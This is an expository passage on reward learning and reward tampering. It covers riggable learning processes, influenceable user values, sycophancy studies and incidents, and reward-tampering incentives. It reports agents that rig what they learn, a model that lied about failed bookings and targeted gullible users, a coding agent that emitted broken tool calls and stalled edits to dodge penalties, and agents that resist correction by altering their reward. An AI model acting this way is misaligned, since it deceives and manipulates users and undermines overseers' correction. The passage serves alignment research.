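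Defenders don't need people to be perfectly consistent, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume only that a person's choices approximately follow a utility function, with some randomness. The hidden parameter can also be narrow in scope, such as the plan of a house or a set of tests a program must pass. For tasks like these, the assumption does little harm, and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor. The assumption is much harder to defend for a robot that runs a household for years, because the family may disagree about what a good evening is and may never settle it.

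## How an agent can gain by steering what it learns about values

In an assistance game, what the person wants is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can learn it but not change it. Many other designs define the right reward by something that happens later, such as a parent's answer to a question, and the agent can often influence that answer. Suppose a household robot must wash the pans tonight if a parent says so, but letting them soak is easier. Instead of asking "Should I wash these tonight?", the robot could ask "You don't mind if these soak, do you?" and probably get the easier job.

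In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg analyze agents that learn a reward function while maximizing it. Such an agent can gain by acting so that its learning rule, applied correctly, produces a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In their model, the agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one, producing a complete record $h$. The designers supply a learning process $\rho$, which gives the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ that $R$ is the right reward function given that record. The agent also has a prior $\xi$ over possible environments $\mu$, each of which specifies how the world would respond to the agent's actions. The agent chooses its policy $\pi$ by Dewey's rule, using the probabilities from $\rho$. This rule gave the robot a reason to wait and hear what the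 family wanted for dinner, but it can also give the robot a reason to influence which answer it hears.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with, on average:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R\quad\text{is the same for every }\pi$$

Here $h_m$ is the record so far, and the condition must hold at every point. Like the earlier weighted average of candidate utilities, an average of reward functions is a reward function. If some policy can shift this average, the process is riggable.

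A process is uninfluenceable if the agent only discovers facts that it can't change. Formally, there must be a fixed rule $\eta$, which assigns reward functions to environments, such that for every $R$ and $h$

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The agent uses its record to work out which environment it is in, and $\eta$ then gives the reward function for that environment. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out, but not which environment it is in.

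### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child choosing between two careers. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor function is harder to satisfy and gives 1. The child asks one parent, who answers "banker" or "doctor", and takes that answer as final. The properties of this learning process depend on the child's prior beliefs about the parents, even though the process itself stays the same.

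| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

With the first prior, what both parents think is a fact that the child can discover by asking either one. With the third, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, and asks the mother.

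The process is unriggable under the second prior because both parents are equally likely to say "banker", but it is still influenceable. In one environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this environment and the one in which both parents would say "banker" remain equally likely. The process then gives the banker function probability 1, so $\eta$ must assign that function to both environments. But if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning requires $\eta$ to assign the doctor function to the first environment, and no fixed $\eta$ can do both. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the result, although the child doesn't know which choice leads to which result.

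In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with medical trials, in which an uninfluenceable learning process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, and an unriggable one is like a treatment whose effects cancel out on average.

### Why a fair coin is not enough

An agent's influence over its reward function can do harm even if the effects cancel out on average, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess-playing agent. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it normally earns reward if its own side does well. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that if it plays white, it earns reward when white fails to win. Whether or not it swaps them, it has a probability of 1/2 of ending up with each reward function, so the process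 is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, the agent might earn an average reward of about 0.5 by playing to win and nearly 1 by swapping the rewards and playing to lose. It therefore swaps them and tries to lose, although it was designed to play to win.

An agent can also replace a slow source of information with a quick one. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an agent that can either wait for a person to confirm its reward function or choose one at random. Suppose the household robot thinks the family is equally likely to want pasta or rice, and its learning process lets a coin toss settle the question. Waiting for a parent to come home is again worth 0.9. The robot calculates that tossing a coin at six o'clock and cooking the chosen dish is worth 1, so it tosses the coin. It then serves the wrong dinner half the time, so the true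 average is 0.5.

Rohin Shah gives another example in the Alignment Newsletter. A student could manipulate a teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late deadlines for hard ones. The overall mix of deadlines would stay the same, so the process would be unriggable, but the student would have a much easier year.

### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% may raise or lower that estimate after seeing new data, but can't expect the data to raise it on average. A forecaster who expected that should already have given a higher estimate. Similarly, the average of the agent's later beliefs about its environment equals its present beliefs, whatever it plans to do, so if $\eta$ is fixed, the average reward function can't depend on the agent's plans.

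The converse holds in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every complete record, and therefore the same optimal behavior. The construction may require a larger set of possible environments. It works because there are usually many more environments than records, which leaves enough freedom to choose an $\eta$ that fits.

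For the child with the second prior, one solution assigns twice the banker function to the environment where both parents say "banker", twice the doctor function to the one where both say "doctor", and zero to the two where they disagree. After the mother says "banker", the child averages twice the banker function with zero, which gives the banker function, as required. But this solution teaches the child that no career matters if the parents disagree, which nobody would intend.

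The extra environments are sometimes impossible. Suppose both parents write down their answers before the child chooses whom to ask, and the child then sees both. The construction now needs 16 environments, including 12 in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The theorem, which also applies to the chess agent, therefore doesn't show that an unriggable process learns about anything real.

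A follow-up post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, offers a more intuitive version, in which a ghost decides on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child would see the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but now the ghost's opinion is a fact to discover. If the child finds the ghost's diary, the chance of hearing "banker" changes equally for both parents. But if there is no ghost and the child finds the mother's diary, which shows that she will say "banker", the chance becomes 1 for the mother and stays at 1/2 for the father, so the process becomes riggable. A process that is unriggable but influenceable thus depends on a coincidence that extra information will usually remove.

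### Giving up reward under every candidate

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every standard it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right.

| Child's action | Reward under the banker function | Reward under the doctor function |
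|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father gives more reward under both functions. But the child's choice of parent also determines which function is the right one. Asking the mother makes it the banker function and yields 9, while asking the father makes it the doctor function and yields 1. The child therefore asks the mother, which Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. The student in Shah's example does the same by spending today talking the teacher into a later deadline, although starting the project today would be best for any fixed deadline.

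An agent that has an unriggable learning process and acts optimally never chooses a plan that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. Both plans lead to the same average reward function, so the agent can't make up for the worse plan's losses by ending up with a function that is easier to satisfy.

The theorem for riggable processes is that each can be relabeled so that the agent makes such a sacrifice. Relabeling replaces the candidate reward functions with others in a consistent way, but keeps the rest of the process, including what the agent can ask, what it might hear and how it updates. The proof starts from a point where two actions lead to different average reward functions. The new functions are chosen so that the first action always yields one point less reward than the second but leads to a function that is easier to satisfy, so the agent takes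 the first action.

The theorem doesn't show that a particular riggable agent will behave this badly. If there were no penalty for asking the mother, the child would lose nothing under either function by asking her. But designers who keep a riggable process and change only what it is learning about can't assume the agent will remain harmless.

The words "with certainty" are needed because a sensible agent may accept an expected loss under every candidate value function. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* makes this point in general terms. Suppose the robot will find out whether the family wants pasta or rice, each equally likely, and then cook it. The right dinner is worth 1, the wrong one −2, and no dinner 0. Judged by the pasta function alone, this plan is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the rice function gives the same result. The plan is therefore worse than cooking nothing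 under either function, even though the family always gets the right dinner.

### Three failures in a small grid

To test whether agents would learn such behavior by themselves, Armstrong and colleagues put the child's problem into a grid of 12 squares. From the agent's starting square, the father is one square west, the mother two squares east, money one square north, and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the agent reaches determines its reward function. Before then, the learning process gives each function a probability of 1/2.

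The researchers compared this ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, for which the right reward function is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. They judged both agents by the mother's answer. Both learned by Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, and the researchers repeated each training run 1,000 times. The table gives the best policies' rewards.

| What the agent expects | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
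|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

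In the first case, the ordinary agent asks the mother a question whose answer it already knows. Its learning process gives the banker function a probability of 1 only if the record includes her answer, so the agent walks to her and back before collecting the money. The counterfactual agent goes straight north. The detour reduces the reward by 0.4 under either reward function, so it is a small example of sacrificing reward with certainty.

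The second failure is more serious. The agent can predict that either parent will say "doctor", after which it could earn at most 0.7. As long as it doesn't ask, it values the money at 5, half of 10. It therefore avoids the question and takes the money, which is worth nothing to a doctor.

In the third case, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it ends up with −0.3 by the mother's standard. This result depends on treating her answer as correct. By the father's standard, the ordinary agent would have done well. The refusal to ask doesn't depend on that choice, since both parents would have said "doctor".

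The grid is tiny and the researchers built it to show these problems, so it provides no estimate of how often they would arise elsewhere. It does show that trial and error can lead an agent to steer what it learns, even if the agent has no understanding of manipulation.

### Small changes that make a process riggable

It can be hard to tell from a description whether a process is riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to the private part of a forum if they know the password. If the bot can only send users a fixed message asking for the password, the process is uninfluenceable. But if it can send any message, it can tell every user the password and then admit them all. The bot's actions then partly determine whether a user knows the password, which previously depended only on the user.

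More careful learning can be more riggable. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by consulting two guards, one of whom always lies. It could immediately ask a guard at random and accept the answer. It may well learn the wrong thing this way, but this is a proper learning process because the answer depends on facts the AI doesn't control. Alternatively, it could investigate until it is certain which guard is truthful, and then accept that guard's answer. This lets the AI choose when to become certain. If it expects the truthful guard to say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it can stop investigating just short of certainty, or use the time to force the guard to change the answer.

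A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still be wrong, as the first guard also shows. For example, a process that took its reward function from a coin tossed yesterday would be uninfluenceable but useless. The learned reward function can also give the agent a reason to manipulate people. One commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. The agent can't influence what it learns, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

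### The reward that would have been written

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain with three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what was written. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour can write one itself. The third instruction is to maximize the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own, but it learns nothing from this about what would have been there otherwise.

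In general, the designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$, such as doing nothing or going straight to the mother, and define

$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

This is the probability that the original process would have settled on $R$ if the agent had followed the default policy in environment $\mu$. The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent can't change the result, but it can still look for evidence anywhere. In the last row of the table, the counterfactual agent asks the nearby father, because the parents agree and his answer shows what the mother would have said.

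The designers have to choose the default policy well, because in the grid it determined which parent's opinion counted. "If nobody had turned the robot on" would be a poor choice for a household robot, because a family that had never lived with it would have no opinion on how noisy it is. The agent also has to estimate what would have happened on an evening that never takes place, so nobody can check its answer directly. And an instruction about asking a parent works only if the designers can define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply. Armstrong and colleagues regard defining them as a separate unsolved problem.

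Another correction is purely algebraic and adds terms to the reward functions until the average no longer depends on the agent's policy. This makes the process unriggable but can produce strange goals. In one example, the result is 1.5 times one reward function minus 0.5 times another. For the child, such a goal could reward being bad at medicine.

### When people can change the process

Another drawback is that designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, since the agent can affect whether and how they do so. But people want to be able to make such changes. If the designers define an uninfluenceable process badly, the agent will learn about the wrong fact, and no later correction will count unless the original definition allowed for it.

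Riggability doesn't always indicate a fault. Suppose the robot tells a parent that the dishwasher has a quiet cycle, and the parent then allows it to run at night. If the learning process relies on the parent's answer, the robot has changed the expected result by mentioning the quiet cycle, so the process is riggable. But the family would want to know about the quiet cycle. The definition covers true information, leading questions and threats alike, because it depends only on whether the agent's policy changes the expected result, not on how.

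Whether an agent exploits a riggable learning process also depends on how it chooses its actions. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggests that the agent should choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only afterwards. The agent could then be safe even with a riggable process, because it would gain nothing by influencing which reward function it ends up with. The reply was that the current estimate already depends on the agent's earlier actions. This is true, but an agent that shifts its estimate by accident is less worrying than one that plans to. A bigger problem is that the agent loses its reason to ask questions, like the robot that would have started the pasta without waiting for a parent. Researchers who study such incentives with causal diagrams have developed the proposal further.

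Shah instead attributes the problem to training an agent to act while its update rule stays fixed. Suppose a robot's rule is to conclude that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats, and the robot finds apples easier to pick up than bananas. It will learn to throw away the bananas so that Alice eats an apple and it concludes that she likes apples. Shah proposes training the agent's behavior and its update rule together, roughly as in an assistance game, where the agent maximizes expected reward under its prior and so gains nothing by fooling itself. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* accepts that there is no rigging if the prior is about things the agent can't influence. But a prior that gives cake and death equal chances, and is updated on whatever the programmer says, looks like ordinary learning and is entirely riggable. In a reply to that post, Shah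 agrees that assistance games with a bad prior or update rule can still go wrong, though not by rigging relative to their own prior.

In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, two readers disagree about whether people's values exist to be discovered. One argues that people already have narrow values, such as having a nice time, but that their preferences about the long-term future don't yet exist in enough detail to act on and would have to come from long reflection. The other replies that such values must already be implicit in how people's brains work, or people would have no reason to care what the reflection concluded. If the first reader is right, a learning process that the agent can't influence could discover whether a family likes quiet evenings, but for preferences about the long-term future, the designers would have to choose whose reflection counts and under what conditions.

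Armstrong and colleagues suggest a compromise: a process that is "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify at run time. How far the agent can shift the outcome would then matter more than whether it can shift it at all. If the child could raise the chance of "banker" by only two percentage points, it would gain 0.02 × (10 − 1) = 0.18 and would give up no more than that to do so. For a household robot, the limit would depend on how much easier one answer makes its work and how easily it can persuade the family to give that answer.

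## When the agent can change what people want

Suppose a household robot asks, "You don't mind if these soak, do you?" and the family says it doesn't, though it still wants its pans washed. The robot's leading question has made its record of what the family wants inaccurate. If the robot instead leaves the pans a little longer each week until nobody minds a full sink, it can ask a neutral question and get an honest "leave them." The record is then accurate, but only because the robot has changed what the family wants.

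More careful learning doesn't help in the second case, because the robot has learned nothing false. A learning process that the agent can't influence needs a fixed fact to learn about, so designers would have to decide whether to use people's wishes from last year or from this year.

In an assistance game, the parameter $\theta$ that encodes what a person wants never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the agent's actions affect it. In their model, the world responds to an action $a_t$ according to

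$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

which is the probability of moving to state $s_{t+1}$ and leaving the person with $\theta_{t+1}$. Here $\theta$ covers everything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any action, even one taken while the person has a different $\theta$. Somebody can therefore object today to a change that they would welcome once it had happened. If no policy is best by every $\theta$ the person could come to have, designers must choose which ones count.

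### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and being left alone restores his natural values. By his natural values, each step in which he sees the theories is worth −100 and each step in which he is left alone is worth 10. By a conspiracy theorist's values, these steps are worth 100 and −100 respectively.

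Suppose the system maximizes Bob's approval at each moment, by the values he has at that moment:

$$U_{\text{real-time}}=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the system takes into account. The first exposure counts as −100 because Bob still has his natural values, but every later one counts as +100.

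| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Influence him at every step, by his values at each moment | Influence him at every step, by his initial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is always to influence him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a more general result for permanent changes. If a person's average approval after the change could exceed the best average available without it, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile, however much approval is lost at first.

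Defending this objective because Bob is satisfied for nine steps out of ten means adding up scores from two versions of Bob as if they used the same scale. If the original Bob could anticipate this calculation, he could protect himself by scoring the first exposure at −10,000. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in response, and the model provides no way to tell which of them is exaggerating.

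### Holding to the values a person starts with

The last column of the table suggests scoring everything by Bob's initial values, which puts $R_{\theta_0}$ in every term of the formula. The system then leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow lost interest in them, it would try to revive that interest.

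Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's present judgments could similarly encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. Periodically updating the reward model might not help, because if the chatbot has kept the client in the same state of mind, the client will give the same judgments again.

Scoring an agent by a person's initial values can also change that person's values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life. He then dislikes that life, but the assistant keeps pushing because the original Derek would have approved.

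### How far ahead the agent looks

Shortening the horizon to one or two steps would protect Bob, because the system would never collect enough approval to make up for the first exposure. It would also rule out any influence that takes many steps. But a short horizon can encourage influence whose harms come later. Clickbait wins a click now but makes the user distrust later recommendations, so a system with a one-step horizon serves it, while a longer horizon gives the system an incentive to avoid it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

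No horizon is therefore safe against every kind of influence. Training with a short horizon can still be a useful safeguard, but designers have to know which kind of influence they are guarding against.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what an agent would do with Bob under each one if he starts with his natural values and the horizon is at least three steps.

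| Objective | Values used for scoring | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks values in and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Still makes Derek a poet and serves clickbait |
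| Constrained real-time | Those he has at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out helpful changes too |
| Myopic | Those he has now, ignoring later steps | Leaves him alone | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Designers must choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

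Under the final-reward objective, the agent converts Bob even with a horizon of one, because Bob approves of the conversion once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this objective, since annotators judge a response after it may already have persuaded them.

ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, accepts a policy $\pi$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

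where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some $\theta$ without doing worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so the system can only leave him alone.

All eight objectives either permit undesirable influence in some example or make the agent too cautious to be useful. The examples are tiny and don't establish how often each objective would fail, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that others may disagree about which results are undesirable. But the system in these examples already knows every set of values the person could have and how each would arise, so learning more about people would not remove the difficulty.

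### Manipulation learned from simulated users

A model trained on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can learn a lot from the conversation about the person who will rate its answer, while a model trained on paid annotators' judgments usually has no information about the annotator. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user ratings might teach a model. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, on its highest- and lowest-rated conversations with users simulated by other language models.

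The model behaved well at first in almost all the tests, but picked up harmful behavior within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and in political chats it agreed with extreme views. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded. It also left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

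In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behavior. The researchers then repeated the therapy training with only 2% of users rewarding it. Short character descriptions presented these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. It still learned to target the 2% when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

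The attempted fixes worked poorly. Harmful behavior in the therapy chats fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem, and a model trained with 2% gullible users scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples improved these scores without fixing the behavior.

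No real people took part, so the experiment can't show how common exploitable feedback is. Most of the learned behavior exploits what users already want or can't see. A false booking confirmation, for example, earns good feedback without changing anybody's values. The advice task comes closer to Bob's case, because users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. However, the researchers call that setup unrealistic. The study is therefore better evidence that an agent can learn to find people's weaknesses than that it will reshape their values.

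### The 2025 sycophancy episode

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

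OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

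This account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. A controlled trial at Meta comes closer to doing so. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot and randomly assigned real users to them. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. The version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the one with none, but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Its tone was also bubblier, and the researchers warn that too much of this training produces repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

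### Feedback and memory in deployed assistants

The company Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two ways in which Composer learned to avoid low rewards. The training system used to discard examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer produced broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also asked unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

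Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks because they are trying to get work done. That is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but less so when the model affects how users judge it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in conversations with Claude. In a sample of 1.5 million, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

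Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, and often regretted it. This is the final-reward problem in real data, because people who don't notice the influence approve of it. But the ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how the same users would have rated better answers. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a reward model of the kind used to train Claude neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such answers.

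Information about a user can make a model more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited agreement with doubtful claims. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when given memories extracted from past chats than when given the chat history itself. But in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalized advice was more comforting but accepted the user's framing of the problem less often.

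Sycophancy also has sources other than user feedback. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 families of models through training and found that most gave way to users before post-training, though post-training affected which questions they did this on. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) likewise attributes sycophancy mainly to pretraining and imitation of example answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for agreeable answers was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

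None of these studies followed users long enough to measure a lasting change in their values. A sycophantic assistant mostly tells people what they already think, so its most likely long-term effect may be closer to lock-in than to Bob's conversion.

### Influence that people would want

Teachers and therapists change what people care about, and people often seek them out for that reason. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so an objective that depends only on those numbers must treat the two cases alike, although many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

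Separating them takes information the model leaves out. One possibility is to let people score changes in their own values. For example, someone might ask an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, which expresses a wish about who they become. But if they later ask for a burger and withdraw the earlier instruction, the assistant still has to decide which request to follow.

Sharma and colleagues suggest judging influence by its effect on the person. An AI disempowers people, in their account, to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Changing someone's behavior or having them defer to advice isn't enough to count as disempowerment. By this standard, a system that gives Bob false beliefs manipulates him, but a trainer that helps Diana act on a real wish to be fit isn't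 manipulating her.

The standard is harder to apply when the values change. The family with the full sink has no false beliefs about its pans, and its members now act consistently with what they want, so the objection has to be to how the robot changed their minds. If it had argued openly that soaking saves work, they could have considered and rejected the argument, but the gradual delay worked because nobody noticed it. The robot's incentive also matters, because a good teacher would change the lesson if the evidence contradicted it, whereas a robot rewarded for the family's approval has a reason to teach them whichever preference is easiest to satisfy.

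## Designs that remove the incentive to change the value model

A household robot can get better ratings by teaching a family to tolerate a full sink, which changes the people who give the ratings. It could also change the equipment that turns people's judgments into reward. Designers can protect the equipment with locks and alarms, but a capable enough robot may get around them. Another approach is to leave the robot able to tamper but give it no reason to.

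### Two kinds of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. The first is to change the reward function, the program that computes the reward, or to interfere with the feedback people use to update it. The household robot might change the penalty for a broken plate from −3 to +3, or block an update that penalizes noise. The second is to corrupt the program's inputs. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived.

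The CoastRunners boat gamed its specification without tampering with the scoring program or its inputs. The boundary between gaming and tampering depends on what designers count as the reward function. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, so an agent could in principle rewrite its own score using only the game's ordinary controls.

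### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyze these incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to control something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. An ordinary reward maximizer that can change its reward function has two kinds of path:

```
action → state of the kitchen  → reward
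action → later reward function → reward
```

Designers want the robot to earn reward only by the first path. The second path makes it possible to earn reward by tampering, but doesn't guarantee that tampering will increase the reward. For example, a robot whose reward function already gives every outcome the maximum score would gain nothing by changing it. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists.

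Some things affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. If those actions will pursue the same goal, the agent's only reason to influence such a thing is to get better information from it, as when a robot wipes its camera lens to see the dishes more clearly.

### Scoring the future by the present reward function

In a grid game called rocks and diamonds, an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The version in Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, gives +1 per step for each diamond in the goal area and −1 per step for each rock. A switch raises the reward for a rock to +10, although the designers still want only diamonds there.

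An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximizes the first of these sums, and an agent that scores the future by its present reward function maximizes the second:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\Theta_k)$$

$\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$. Suppose every plan leaves its objects in the goal area for ten steps.

| Plan | Total by the function in force at each step | Total by the present function |
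|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 10 | 10 |
| Flip the switch, deliver the rock | 100 | −10 |
| Flip the switch, deliver both | 110 | 0 |

The ordinary agent flips the switch and delivers both objects, while the other agent delivers only the diamond. The second agent scores every outcome by $\Theta_k$, which was settled before it acted, so flipping the switch can't make a rock worth more to it.

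Engineers can build this rule directly into an explicit-objective agent by having its planner score every predicted future with the agent's current utility function. The protection weakens if the planner also uses a value function trained on the rewards the agent actually received, because after a few flips of the switch, that function will include the +10 rewards in its predictions. An end-to-end trained policy has no planner that can apply the rule, so if its training rewards include the +10s, it can learn to flip the switch as it would learn any other rewarded behavior.

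### Why one version resists correction

In the original version of the game, the agent's reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes a person standing in the grid, the person corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximizer uses those squares to make rocks and diamonds both worth +1, then collects both.

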